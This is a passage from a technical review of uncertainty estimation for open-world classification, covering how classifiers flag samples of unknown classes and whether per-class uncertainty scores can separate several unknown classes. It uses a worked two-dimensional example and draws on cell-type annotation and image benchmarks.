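# Uncertainty Estimation for Flagging and Separating Several Unknown Classes in Open-World Classification

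## Known classes, unknown classes and the two tasks

Open-world classification is the task of sorting data into classes when the training examples do not cover every class that will appear. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each new input to one of a fixed list of classes, on the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of them. This assumption often fails outside curated test sets, and an input from a missing class still receives a known label unless something in the model's output reveals the mistake. Uncertainty estimates, which are numbers expressing how little a prediction should be trusted, are the usual way to detect such inputs. When the inputs come from several missing classes, a further question is whether the same estimates can help tell those classes apart.

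A *known class* has labelled training examples. An *unknown class* has no labelled examples but occurs in the data to be classified. Papers also call known classes "seen" or "old", and unknown classes "unseen", "novel" or "new".

Cell biology provides a clear example. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in each of many thousands of cells. Biologists then want to assign each cell a type, and they usually start from a reference set labelled by experts. *HiCat* (Bi, Bai and Zhang, 2025) used a human pancreas reference set with four cell types (alpha, beta, delta and gamma) to annotate two other pancreas datasets. Those datasets also contain acinar, ductal, stellate and endothelial cells, which are absent from the reference. A harder test used a lung dataset of 31,305 cells and 44 types, keeping the labels of the ten most abundant types and treating the other 34 types as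 unknown.

Bi and colleagues compared their program, HiCat, with older annotation programs, six of which can mark a cell "unassigned" when it resembles no known type but cannot tell whether two unassigned cells are of the same type. HiCat also clusters the cells, and it uses a cell's cluster number when its classifier has low confidence. In one of the pancreas datasets, it put 441 of 444 ductal cells into a single new group. In the lung, it put 252 of 255 mast cells into a group of their own, but it lumped seven withheld types of supporting-tissue cell into one cluster, flagging most of these cells as new without separating the types. It also failed to flag AT1 cells, which line the air sacs, as new, labelling 736 of 737 as AT2, a known type from the same lining.

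### Features, logits and softmax

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, split a deep neural network into two parts. A feature extractor turns the input $x$ into a vector of numbers, the *features*, which represent the input just before the final layer. The final layer then turns the features into one raw score for each of the $K$ known classes. These scores $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$ are the *logits*. The *softmax* function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

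$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same result, as do −8 and −10, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An input with low logits for every known class can therefore still receive a high probability for one of them.

The denominator sums over only the known classes, so no probability remains for anything else. In *General Supervised Learning Framework for Open World Classification*, Bhavaraju, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) point out that the classifier still maps an input from outside the $k$ known classes into a space of $k$ probabilities, which is inadequate for it. For example, a network that has learned only parrots and cats will probably classify a tiger as one or the other (Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023, *Novel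 Class Discovery*).

Features contain more information than the final layer uses, so two unknown classes may occupy quite different regions of the feature space even though the network has no output for either. This separation isn't guaranteed, because training on known classes favors features that help distinguish those classes. Bi and colleagues criticized older annotation programs for selecting features that mainly distinguish the known cell types.

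### Flagging and grouping

*Flagging* is deciding that a sample belongs to none of the known classes. Most methods compute a *flag score*, a single number per sample, and compare it with a threshold. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, reserved the label 0 for "unknown". With a flag score $u(x)$ that is high for unfamiliar inputs and a threshold $\tau$, the rule becomes

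$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u(x) > \tau \\ \arg\max_c z_c(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The simplest flag score is one minus the largest softmax probability.

*Grouping* is deciding whether two samples $x$ and $x'$ from unknown classes belong to the same class, whatever that class may be. Bhavaraju and colleagues make the same distinction between the two tasks, calling them "identification" and "categorization", and note that most open-set research addresses only identification.

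Even perfect flagging does not show which unknown samples belong to the same class. Ten correctly flagged samples can be divided into classes in 115,975 ways, from a single class of ten to ten classes of one, and the flags are equally compatible with all of them.

### What each established task gives and requires

The tasks that researchers have defined around these two decisions differ in what data the learner receives and what it must do with samples of unknown classes.

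| Task | Data to learn from | Samples of known classes | Samples of unknown classes | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Labelled known classes | Classify | Flag | Sample by sample |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Labelled known classes, sometimes extra outliers | Usually classify | Flag | Sample by sample |
| Novel class discovery | Labelled known classes and an unlabelled pool of unknown classes only | Absent from the pool | Group | After seeing the pool |
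| Open-world semi-supervised learning | Labelled known classes and a mixed unlabelled pool | Classify | Group | After seeing the pool |
| Generalized category discovery | Labelled known classes and a mixed unlabelled pool | Classify | Group | After seeing the pool |
| Open-world recognition | Labelled known classes, then human labels for flagged samples | Classify | Flag, then learn as new known classes | Flags sample by sample, learns in rounds |
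| On-the-fly category discovery | Labelled known classes | Classify | Join an existing new group or open another | Sample by sample |

*Open-set recognition* classifies samples of known classes and rejects all others under the single label "unknown". *Out-of-distribution detection* rejects inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that most work takes "different" to mean "of another class", which makes the underlying problem the same. The remaining differences are conventions. Open-set tests usually divide one dataset by class, for example treating six handwritten digits as known and four as unknown. Out-of-distribution tests use two datasets, such as small photographs of animals and vehicles as known data and photographs of house numbers as unknown. Open-set recognition also discourages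 extra training data, whereas out-of-distribution detection often uses collected outliers and extends to other problems, such as inputs with several labels each.

A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), likewise finds that the main difference between the two tasks is in their benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues add that only open-set recognition also scores accuracy on the known classes, but Yang and colleagues hold that a good out-of-distribution detector must preserve that accuracy too. Both tests contain several unknown classes (four digits in one, ten in the other) but score a method as though there were only one.

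In *novel class discovery*, the learner receives labelled samples of known classes and an *unlabelled pool*, a set of samples without labels from which it may also learn. The two sets are assumed to share no class, so every sample in the pool belongs to an unknown class. The learner therefore doesn't need to flag unknown samples, only to divide the pool into classes. Troisemaine and colleagues report that all the methods they review take the number of unknown classes as given, although some works try to estimate it.

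In practice, a pool is not guaranteed to contain only new classes. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) dropped that assumption. *Generalized category discovery* is the task of classifying the known-class samples in a mixed pool and grouping the rest into unknown classes. The paper compares the learner to an infant in a car who can already name dogs and cars, and who forms categories for cats and bicycles after seeing enough of them. *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) applies the same definition to video.

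Cao, Brbić and Leskovec (2021), in *Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning*, independently proposed nearly the same task and a method for it, ORCA. Their motivating example was a biologist who has labelled the cell types of some tissues and moves on to a new one. He, Liu and Han (2025), in *Category Discovery*, treat the two formulations as equivalent. The formal definitions differ slightly in that Vaze and colleagues assume every known class occurs in the pool, while Cao and colleagues require only that some do.

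In *open-world recognition*, people group the unknown samples into classes. As Bendale and Boult define it, the system flags unknown samples, a labelling process assigns them to $m$ new classes, and the classifier adds these to its list without retraining from scratch. The cycle then repeats. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) adds a step for choosing which flagged samples are worth labelling. Bendale and Boult wanted to automate every step eventually but assumed human labellers in their own work. In the newer cycle that Zhu and colleagues describe, novel class discovery replaces the human labeller.

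### Learning from a pool or deciding on arrival

The last column of the table matters for grouping because a learner with a pool can compare unlabelled samples with one another before it answers. Such a task is *transductive*, meaning that the samples that need answers are available during learning. Open-set recognition is *inductive*, meaning that the learner fixes its rule on labelled data and then decides on each later sample separately.

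Some applications leave no time to collect a pool. *PACO* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes *on-the-fly category discovery*, in which samples arrive in a stream and the learner must immediately assign each one to a known class, a new group formed earlier in the stream, or a new group that starts with this sample. *DP-BOA* (2026) uses the same set-up, with only the labelled known classes available for training. The learner accumulates groups as the stream goes by but cannot go back. According to *PACO*, early errors are hard to correct and tend to spread, so that known classes break into fragments and spurious groups multiply.

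### Why one "unknown" label is often not enough

Flagging an input as unknown can be enough for an immediate decision. Zhu and colleagues describe a self-driving car that meets a deer or a hole in the road, neither of which was in its training data. The car should slow down or stop in both cases, and a low confidence score is enough to trigger that. But for the car to learn from the encounter, deer and holes must become separate classes.

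The need to separate unknown classes from one another is easier to see in biology. *MethyAnno*, a paper on annotating cells from DNA-methylation data, notes that cells of unseen types may be rare subtypes, cells in transition between types or new discoveries. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of computational methods in single-cell transcriptomic cell type annotation*, warn that new cell types around a tumour may affect how the disease progresses or responds to treatment, and that "unassigned" cells need further clustering before they can be studied. Similarly, *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (2026), on assistants that learn a user's own concepts, finds that open-set methods typically stop at the label "unknown", although an assistant must also give each new concept an identity.

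A known class has labelled examples, a name and its own output in the network's final layer, while an unknown class has none of these, so a method starts with no distinction between one unknown class and another. The number a method gives to a group is arbitrary. Swapping the numbers of HiCat's ductal and acinar clusters throughout, for example, would not change how it groups the cells. Evaluators must therefore match groups to true classes before they can count correct answers. The number of unknown classes is usually not known either, so a method cannot just sort examples into a fixed number of groups.

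The data alone may not determine how they should be divided into classes. Troisemaine and colleagues give the example of a clustering algorithm that sorts pictures by dominant colour. Its clusters are statistically sound but useless to someone who wanted birds, flowers and fish. Vaze and colleagues describe a dataset of car photographs that could be divided by manufacturer, model or variant, and they propose using the labelled classes to determine which division counts. On that view, a method uses the known classes both to flag inputs that belong to none of them and as examples of what a class looks like and how broad it should be.

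### A running example in two dimensions

Real features have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show most of what can go right and wrong. Let each sample be a point $x = (x_1, x_2)$ in a plane, and let there be five classes. Two of them, K1 and K2, are known:

| Class | Status | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Known | (−3, 0) |
| K2 | Known | (3, 0) |
| U1 | Unknown | (0, 6) |
| U2 | Unknown | (0, −6) |
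| U3 | Unknown | (9, 0) |

Each class is a round cloud of points whose two coordinates vary independently around the centre with variance one. A circle of radius 3 around the centre contains about 99 per cent of a class. From left to right, the circles for K1, K2 and U3 lie side by side along the horizontal axis, with neighbouring circles touching at (0, 0) and (6, 0). U1 is centred 6 units above (0, 0) and U2 is centred 6 units below it. Both are 6.7 units from each known centre and 12 units from one another. U3 is 6 units from K2 and 12 from K1.

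The learner has labelled points from K1 and K2 only. If those two classes are equally common, the best possible classifier has the logits $z_1 = -3x_1$ and $z_2 = 3x_1$. At the point (0.5, 0), softmax gives K2 a probability of 0.95. The boundary between the classes is the vertical axis, and the classifier assigns every point to its right, however far away, to K2. U3 lies on that side, much as the AT1 cells lay on the AT2 side of HiCat's classifier. Neither logit includes the height $x_2$, because it does not help tell K1 from K2, but height is what separates U1 from U2.

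A large unlabelled pool from all five classes forms five visible clusters, two of which are the known classes K1 and K2. From a single point at (0, 6), we can tell only that it is far from K1 and K2. A second point at (0.4, 5.5) is weak evidence that the two belong to the same unknown class, provided that unknown classes are about as wide as the known ones.

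## What a single uncertainty score can and cannot tell

Most flag scores in common use start from the classifier's output. In the running example, these scores miss U3 completely and give U1 and U2 the same value.

### Scores from probabilities and logits

The simplest flag score, one minus the highest softmax probability, is also the oldest and still a standard baseline:

$$u_{\max}(x) = 1 - \max_c p(c \mid x)$$

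It ignores how the remaining probability spreads over the other classes. *Entropy* takes this into account:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ known classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and the maximum for two classes is 0.69.

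The *energy score* uses the logits directly:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{z_c(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1. Energy is high when every logit is low, so the rule flags samples with high energy. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect softmax probabilities. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of −8 and −10, but the energies are −12.1 and 7.9.

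Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, compared such scores on four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unknown samples were images from outside those classes. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown sample gets a higher flag score than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest softmax probability gave an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.87. Energy did better on the two convolutional networks (0.83 and 0.92) and worse on the two transformers (0.71 and 0.77).

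### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and remains however much data one collects. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. A sample from an unknown class looks like a clear case of missing knowledge, so the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) recommend epistemic uncertainty as the first choice for flagging such samples.

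One trained network does not provide enough information to separate the two. The usual solution is an ensemble, meaning $M$ copies of the network trained from different random starting points. Let $p_m$ be the prediction of copy $m$ and $\bar p$ the average of all $M$ predictions. The entropy of the average is the total uncertainty, the average of the entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of model:

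$$I(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If every copy gives two classes 50 per cent each, total and aleatoric uncertainty are both 0.69 nats, and mutual information is zero. If half the copies are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, total uncertainty is still 0.69 nats, but aleatoric uncertainty is zero and mutual information is 0.69 nats.

Mutual information is only one meaning of "epistemic". Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position* that others use the word for the number of plausible models, or for a low density of training data around the sample's features.

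### The scores on the running example

The classifier in the running example has log-odds of $6x_1$ in favour of K2. To compute mutual information, the example uses two equally likely models with log-odds $6x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $6x_1 - 0.5x_2$, whose boundaries tilt in opposite directions. Both fit the labelled samples well because those samples have heights $x_2$ near zero.

| Point | One minus highest probability | Entropy | Energy | Mutual information |
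|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of K2, (3, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −9.0 | 0.00 |
| Between K1 and K2, (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.7 | 0.00 |
| Centre of U1, (0, 6) | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.7 | 0.50 |
| Centre of U2, (0, −6) | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.7 | 0.50 |
| Centre of U3, (9, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −27.0 | 0.00 |

At U1 the two tilted models have log-odds of +3 and −3, so their probabilities for K2 are 0.95 and 0.05. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.19, their average has an entropy of 0.69, and the difference is 0.50. At U2 the models swap predictions, so all three values are the same.

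Mutual information has the advantage here of separating U1 from the point (0, 0), where a stray sample of K1 or K2 might fall. Each of the other three scores has the same value at both points.

U3 has log-odds of 54 in favour of K2, so the predicted probability that it is not K2 is about $4 \times 10^{-24}$. U3 is at height zero, where the tilt makes no difference, so its mutual information is also zero. Energy is even lower at U3 than at the centre of K2, and the standard rule flags only high energy. A rule that also flagged unusually low energy would catch U3, since most K2 samples have energies between −3 and −15.

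The comparison also holds for whole classes. The first three scores all rise as $x_1$ approaches zero from either side, so they rank every point in the same order. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of known samples will flag 82 per cent of both U1 and U2 but almost none of U3. The AUROC is 0.97 for U1 and for U2 and zero for U3. Pooling the three classes in equal numbers gives an AUROC of 0.64, from which a reader cannot tell that the scores detect U1 and U2 well but miss U3.

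Grouping requires telling U1 from U2, and all four scores have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on this task. No threshold or range of values can separate the two classes. Different values are not good evidence of different classes either, since one minus the highest probability is 0.5 at the centre of U1 and 0.002 one unit to the side, still well inside U1. Some of the information is lost by summing over the known classes, so *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) splits mutual information into a separate contribution from each known class.

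Another family of scores measures distance in feature space. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a sample with features $f$ is

$$d(x)^2 = \min_c \; (f - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of known class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance that the known classes share. In the running example this is the ordinary distance to the nearest known centre, which is 6.7 for U1 and U2 and 6 for U3. Since 95 per cent of known samples lie within 2.4 of their centre, the distance flags all three classes. But U1 and U2 are tied again, and individual samples of U3 overlap with them in distance.

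Balachandran (2026) proved a general version of this limit in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. If a detector fits a single Gaussian to known samples, its AUROC on a shifted class with the same covariance depends on the length of the shift, measured in units of the known data's spread, but not on its direction. The AUROC is therefore the same for U1 and U2, whose shifts differ only in direction.

### The argument that label uncertainty is a different question

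Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that failures such as the one at U3 have no simple fix. Their argument has four steps:

1. A classifier trained only on known classes learns features that separate those classes from one another. It has no reason to learn features that separate them from anything else.
2. Even if the features do differ between known and unknown samples, a method fitted to known samples alone cannot determine which directions in feature space matter.
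3. Uncertainty about which known label is correct is not uncertainty about whether any known label is correct.
4. Common remedies, such as ensembles, larger models and extra training classes, leave this mismatch in place.

They conclude that such scores can do reasonably well on benchmarks and still have errors that no change of formula will remove.

### Do the features contain the difference?

To illustrate the first step, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats' features, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs, barely better than chance. Telling airplanes, cats and trucks apart does not require the features that separate cats from dogs.

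Three classes are very few, so they also tested networks trained on all of ImageNet-1K. For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of known and unknown samples labelled as such, which no real detector has. They treat the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC as the error that no feature-based method can remove, though this is an estimate and not a strict limit, because a curved boundary might do better than a linear one. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet-1K, the shortfall was still over 5 per cent for the largest network tested, a ViT-G/14 pre-trained with DINOv2 on internet-scale data.

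Balachandran's results suggest that a network often retains the information needed to separate known from unknown samples. Across 19 settings with text, documents and images, a linear classifier trained on labeled known and unknown samples separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Its inputs were 77 measurements of how the features change when parts of the network are switched off. Detectors fitted only to known samples did about as well when the unknown class was very different from the known ones. But for a held-out newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the best such detector reached only 0.60, compared with 0.88 for the linear classifier.

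Some of the loss may also be specific to the final layer. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) found that known classes become better organised through the depth of a network but overlap more with unknown samples at the end. Adding a sample's path through all the layers to a distance score lowered the error rate in 135 to 150 of 160 comparisons, depending on the distance score. For networks that locate objects in images, *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) similarly recommends that a detector use the features just before the layers built only for the known classes. The first step of the argument is thus strongest for final-layer features of networks trained on few classes.

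The evidence for the second step, about directions, is stronger. Li and colleagues used the unknown samples to choose the feature directions that best separated them from known samples. Computing the Mahalanobis distance with only those directions raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others. The researchers found the same problem when they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines with an additional "unknown" class made of cups and skyscrapers. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines.

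The gap Balachandran reports between the trained reader and the other detectors independently supports this. Both results concern detectors that have no access to samples of the unknown classes. A learner with an unlabelled pool has an advantage because the pool contains such samples, although they are not marked as unknown.

### Uncertain known samples and confident unknown ones

A known sample can have high label uncertainty because it is ambiguous, not because it is novel. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and the logit-based scores are high on these images even though they are ordinary members of the dataset. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 when they tried to separate such images from ImageNet-OOD.

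An unknown sample can also receive a confident label, as U3 does. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled clear photographs of dogs as trucks with high confidence. When a threshold on the highest softmax probability was set to accept 95 per cent of known samples, it also accepted 66.5 per cent of unknown samples on average across 14 larger models and three sets of unknown images.

Mistakes on known classes add to the overlap. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained with some incorrect labels and found that known samples misclassified with low confidence fall in the same score range as unknown samples. These low-confidence mistakes made up 93 per cent of all errors on known classes. Valdenegro-Toro shows the overlap in a much easier case, a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. Entropy separates the two with an AUROC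 of 0.97, yet some malformed digits have high entropy and some clothes have very low entropy.

According to *Mining the Shadows* (2026), unknown samples with a high score for one class still differ from real members of that class in their other logits, which can help catch some confident mistakes. A real cat photograph would also raise the logits of related animals, whereas an unknown object that resembles a cat might not. The paper's theory assumes that unknown samples resemble a single known class without resembling its relatives, which will not always be true. The method also needs many known classes. It does not help in the running example, where the two logits are negatives of each other and the second adds no information.

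The two quantities therefore differ, as stated in the third step, but they are also correlated. Gursoy and Mansard report AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87 for the highest softmax probability, which is far above chance. Whether that is good enough depends on which unknown classes appear, so it can't be judged from an average over benchmarks.

### Does epistemic uncertainty escape the problem?

Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot measure novelty. With unlimited data from the known classes, the model's parameters would become certain and mutual information would fall to zero everywhere, but unknown classes would still exist. In the running example, if more labelled samples reduce the tilt of the two models from 0.5 to 0.1, mutual information at U1 drops from 0.50 to 0.04 nats, although U1 has not moved.

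An experiment on airplanes, dogs and trucks tested this with a Bayesian final layer, which represents uncertainty about its weights. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary model. However, the thought experiment assumes that data from the known classes determines the model's behaviour everywhere. A more flexible model, whose behaviour can vary where it has no data, could keep its epistemic uncertainty there.

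Mutual information also has a ceiling. Aldomà and colleagues stress that it cannot exceed $\log M$ for an ensemble of $M$ models, so the limit is 0.69 nats for the two models in the running example. Classes centred at (0, 12) and (0, 20) would score 0.68 and 0.69, so the score hardly distinguishes them even though their centres are eight units apart.

They also trained five models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on a mixture of 80 per cent CIFAR-10 images and 20 per cent photographs of house numbers. They removed the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Ranking by mutual information gave the worst result, worse than both aleatoric uncertainty and the highest softmax probability.

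Other recent comparisons are less unfavorable to epistemic scores, but they are narrower. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information was the best of three epistemic measures when CIFAR-10 was the known data, but did not show that it beats simpler scores. It also warns that AUROC reflects both the quality of a measure and the kind of shift being tested. In *probly* (2026), a benchmark on ImageNet, results depended heavily on how a method represents epistemic uncertainty. Evidential models, which try to estimate it with a single network, were among the worst.

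Aldomà and colleagues propose a third kind, *domain uncertainty*, based on the probability $p(x)$ of the input under the training data. In the running example it would flag U1, U2 and U3, since known samples are extremely rare at all three centres, but its value is again the same at U1 and U2. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that $p(x)$ is very hard to estimate for images, and they demonstrated the benefit of domain uncertainty using the true $p(x)$, which is not available in practice.

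Li and colleagues object to $p(x)$ on principle, because deciding whether a sample is new requires comparing its probability under the new classes with its probability under the known ones, and $p(x)$ gives only the second. Suppose known samples follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and unknown samples follow one centred at 2, both with variance one. Flagging points with low probability under the correct model of the known data gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the known data badly but reaches 0.92, because it ranks points by how far right they are and the unknown class lies to the right.

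### Unknown samples that overlap known classes

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, address unknown samples that closely resemble known classes. They worked with three datasets of network traffic from industrial control systems and treated half the classes in each as unknown. Their flag score measures how a prediction responds to random noise in the network's weights. They make several noisy copies of the trained network, average the copies' predictions into one set of class probabilities $\tilde p_c$, and measure how far the log-odds of each class have moved from those of the original prediction $p_c$:

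$$u_{\text{noise}}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{K} \left(\log\frac{\tilde p_c}{1-\tilde p_c} - \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\right)^2}$$

The noise in each layer is proportional to the spread of that layer's weights. Unusually, a low value marks a sample as unknown. Zhao and colleagues reason that noise disrupts what the network has learned about known classes, which changes its predictions for them consistently, while the effects of the noise on unknown samples average out.

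A simpler explanation may be that the score mostly reflects how extreme the original prediction was. This would happen if the noisy predictions carried little information about the input, as they probably did on one dataset, where the noise was four times as large as the spread of the weights. In the running example, the noisy predictions at U1 and U2 average about 0.5, the same as the original predictions, so the score flags both. The original prediction at U3 is very extreme and moves a long way under the noise, so the score accepts U3 as known.

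Zhao and colleagues found that this score overlaps for known and unknown samples when their classes overlap. They therefore use it only to pick an initial set of unknown samples. A second classifier learns to separate these from the labelled known samples and then searches the remaining data for more unknowns. A decision tree trained on the enlarged set makes a final pass. The table gives accuracy in per cent, counting a known sample as correct if it receives the right class and an unknown sample as correct if it receives the label "unknown".

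| Dataset | Noise score alone | Full method | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA | 71.96 | 99.96 | 99.89 |
| GAS | 72.96 | 95.27 | 89.05 |
| ELECTRA | 99.65 | 99.66 | 99.62 |

The noise score is sufficient on ELECTRA, but on SCADA and GAS almost all the improvement comes from the later stages, which train on the unlabelled test data, including its unknown samples. Zhao and colleagues also used a fifth of the unknown-class samples for validation, to choose the threshold and the amount of noise. Comparisons with methods that judge each sample separately are therefore uneven. The result fits Li and colleagues' point about directions, since it was access to samples of the unknown classes that helped with overlapping classes.

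Even on GAS, the method missed 11 per cent of unknown samples. It also gives every unknown class the same label, because its later stages learn only a boundary between known and unknown. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work to recognise individual unknown classes by clustering.

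## Uncertainty broken down by class

A flag score combines the doubt about every known class into one number, so two unknown classes can receive the same score for different reasons. A jackal might score high because it resembles both dogs and wolves, and a fox because it resembles both dogs and cats. A vector with one uncertainty for each known class would record that difference. It can separate some unknown classes that a single number merges, but not U1 and U2 in the running example.

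### Dividing mutual information among the known classes

Toure and Stephens, in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide mutual information, which measures disagreement among several models, into one share per known class. Let $p_k$ be the probability that one model gives to class $k$, $\mu_k$ its average over the models, and $\mathrm{Var}[p_k]$ its variance over the models. Entropy is a sum of separate terms, one for each class, and the second derivative of each term is $-1/p_k$. A second-order expansion around the average prediction $\mu$ therefore contains no products of different classes:

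$$H(p) \approx H(\mu) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial H}{\partial p_k}(p_k - \mu_k) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(p_k - \mu_k)^2}{\mu_k}$$

Averaging over the models removes the linear term, because the deviations from $\mu_k$ average to zero, and turns the squares into variances. Mutual information is $H(\mu)$ minus the average of $H(p)$, so

$$I(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k(x), \qquad C_k(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k}.$$

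Suppose the known classes are dog, wolf and cat, and two equally likely models make the following predictions for a jackal and a fox.

| Sample | Model A | Model B | $C$ for dog, wolf, cat | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.033, 0.067, 0) | 0.107 |
| Fox | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | (0.033, 0, 0.067) | 0.107 |

For the jackal, the probability of "dog" has mean 0.6 and variance 0.04, so its share is 0.04/1.2 = 0.033. "Wolf" has the same variance but a mean of 0.3, so its share is twice as large. The models agree about "cat", so it contributes nothing. The shares add up to 0.100, close to the exact mutual information of 0.107. For the fox, "wolf" and "cat" swap roles, which changes the vector of shares but not the mutual information, the entropy or the highest average probability.

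The example uses the population variance, which divides by the number of models. Toure and Stephens divide by one less than that number, which would double every $C_k$ here but makes little difference with the 50 predictions per image that they use in one experiment.

### Rare classes and the skewness check

Toure and Stephens divide by $\mu_k$ because the variance is close to zero for improbable classes. However strongly the models disagree, a probability with mean 0.01 cannot have a variance above 0.0099, whereas $C_k$ can reach 0.495.

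Mutual information can also be divided exactly by class, with class $k$ receiving the average of $p_k \log(p_k/\mu_k)$. For the jackal the exact shares are 0.034, 0.073 and 0. Toure and Stephens prefer $C_k$ because the exact share also shrinks for improbable classes, and is at most 0.046 for a class with mean 0.01. But $C_k$ can be about ten times the exact share for such a class, so part of its sensitivity to rare classes is approximation error.

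They provide a check for this error, based on the next term of the expansion. With $m_{3,k}$ for the average of $(p_k - \mu_k)^3$, which measures skewness, the ratio of the third-order term to the second-order term is

$$\rho_k = \frac{|m_{3,k}|}{3\,\mu_k\,\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}.$$

They treat $C_k$ as unreliable when $\rho_k$ exceeds 0.3, a practical cutoff rather than a universal one. Suppose nine of ten models give a class almost no probability and the tenth gives it 0.1. Then $C_k$ is 0.045, about twice the exact share of 0.023, and $\rho_k$ is 2.7. Subtracting the third-order term would give −0.075, which is worse because an uncertainty cannot be negative, so the ratio serves only as a warning.

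The check also misses some errors. At the centre of U1, the two tilted models of the running example give K2 probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. These are symmetric around their mean, so $\rho_k$ is zero, even though the two shares add up to 0.41 and mutual information is 0.50.

When there are many classes, the overestimates for improbable ones can add up. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the sum of the class shares was 17 per cent higher than the mutual information for one type of Bayesian network and 89 per cent higher for a network that used dropout, which switches off random units to vary the predictions.

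### Tests on retinal photographs and unfamiliar data

The clearest evidence that the vector contains more information than its sum comes from known classes. Toure and Stephens trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease from 0 (healthy) to 3 (severe). Mutual information averaged 0.024 nats when the network mistook grade 3 for grade 0, and 0.027 when it mistook grade 3 for grade 2. These averages barely distinguish the two errors, but the vector was concentrated on grade 2 in the first case and had a high share for grade 0 in the second.

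They then tested the scores on samples unlike the training data. In one experiment, a Bayesian network learned to sort small pictures of clothing into ten types, and the unknown samples were 10,000 pictures of handwritten Japanese characters. In the other, a network learned to predict whether intensive-care patients would survive from 44 measurements per patient, and the unknown samples were the records of 5,400 newborns. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five training runs.

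| Flag score | Clothing vs. characters | Patients vs. newborns |
|---|---|---|
| One minus highest probability | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Sum of variances | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of $C_k$ | 0.735 | 0.815 |

The sum of the shares came first on both datasets, but its lead over mutual information was about as large as the variation between runs. With an ensemble on the hospital data, the lead shrank to 0.753 against 0.752. On the clothing data, the lead comes from approximation error. Unfamiliar samples produce more skewed predictions, which makes this error larger and raises their scores.

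Each class's share of the uncertainty was a worse score for flagging samples than the sum of the shares. Among the clothing classes, the AUROC of a single share ranged from 0.537 for ankle boots to 0.683 for bags. In the hospital data, the share of the "survives" class rose 2.15-fold for newborns, while that of the "dies" class rose only 1.30-fold. The "dies" share alone had an AUROC of 0.740. The sum is therefore the better score when the only goal is to flag samples.

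The Japanese characters come from ten classes, but Toure and Stephens treated them as a single unknown set, so their experiments don't show whether the vector helps group the characters by class.

### Evidential models

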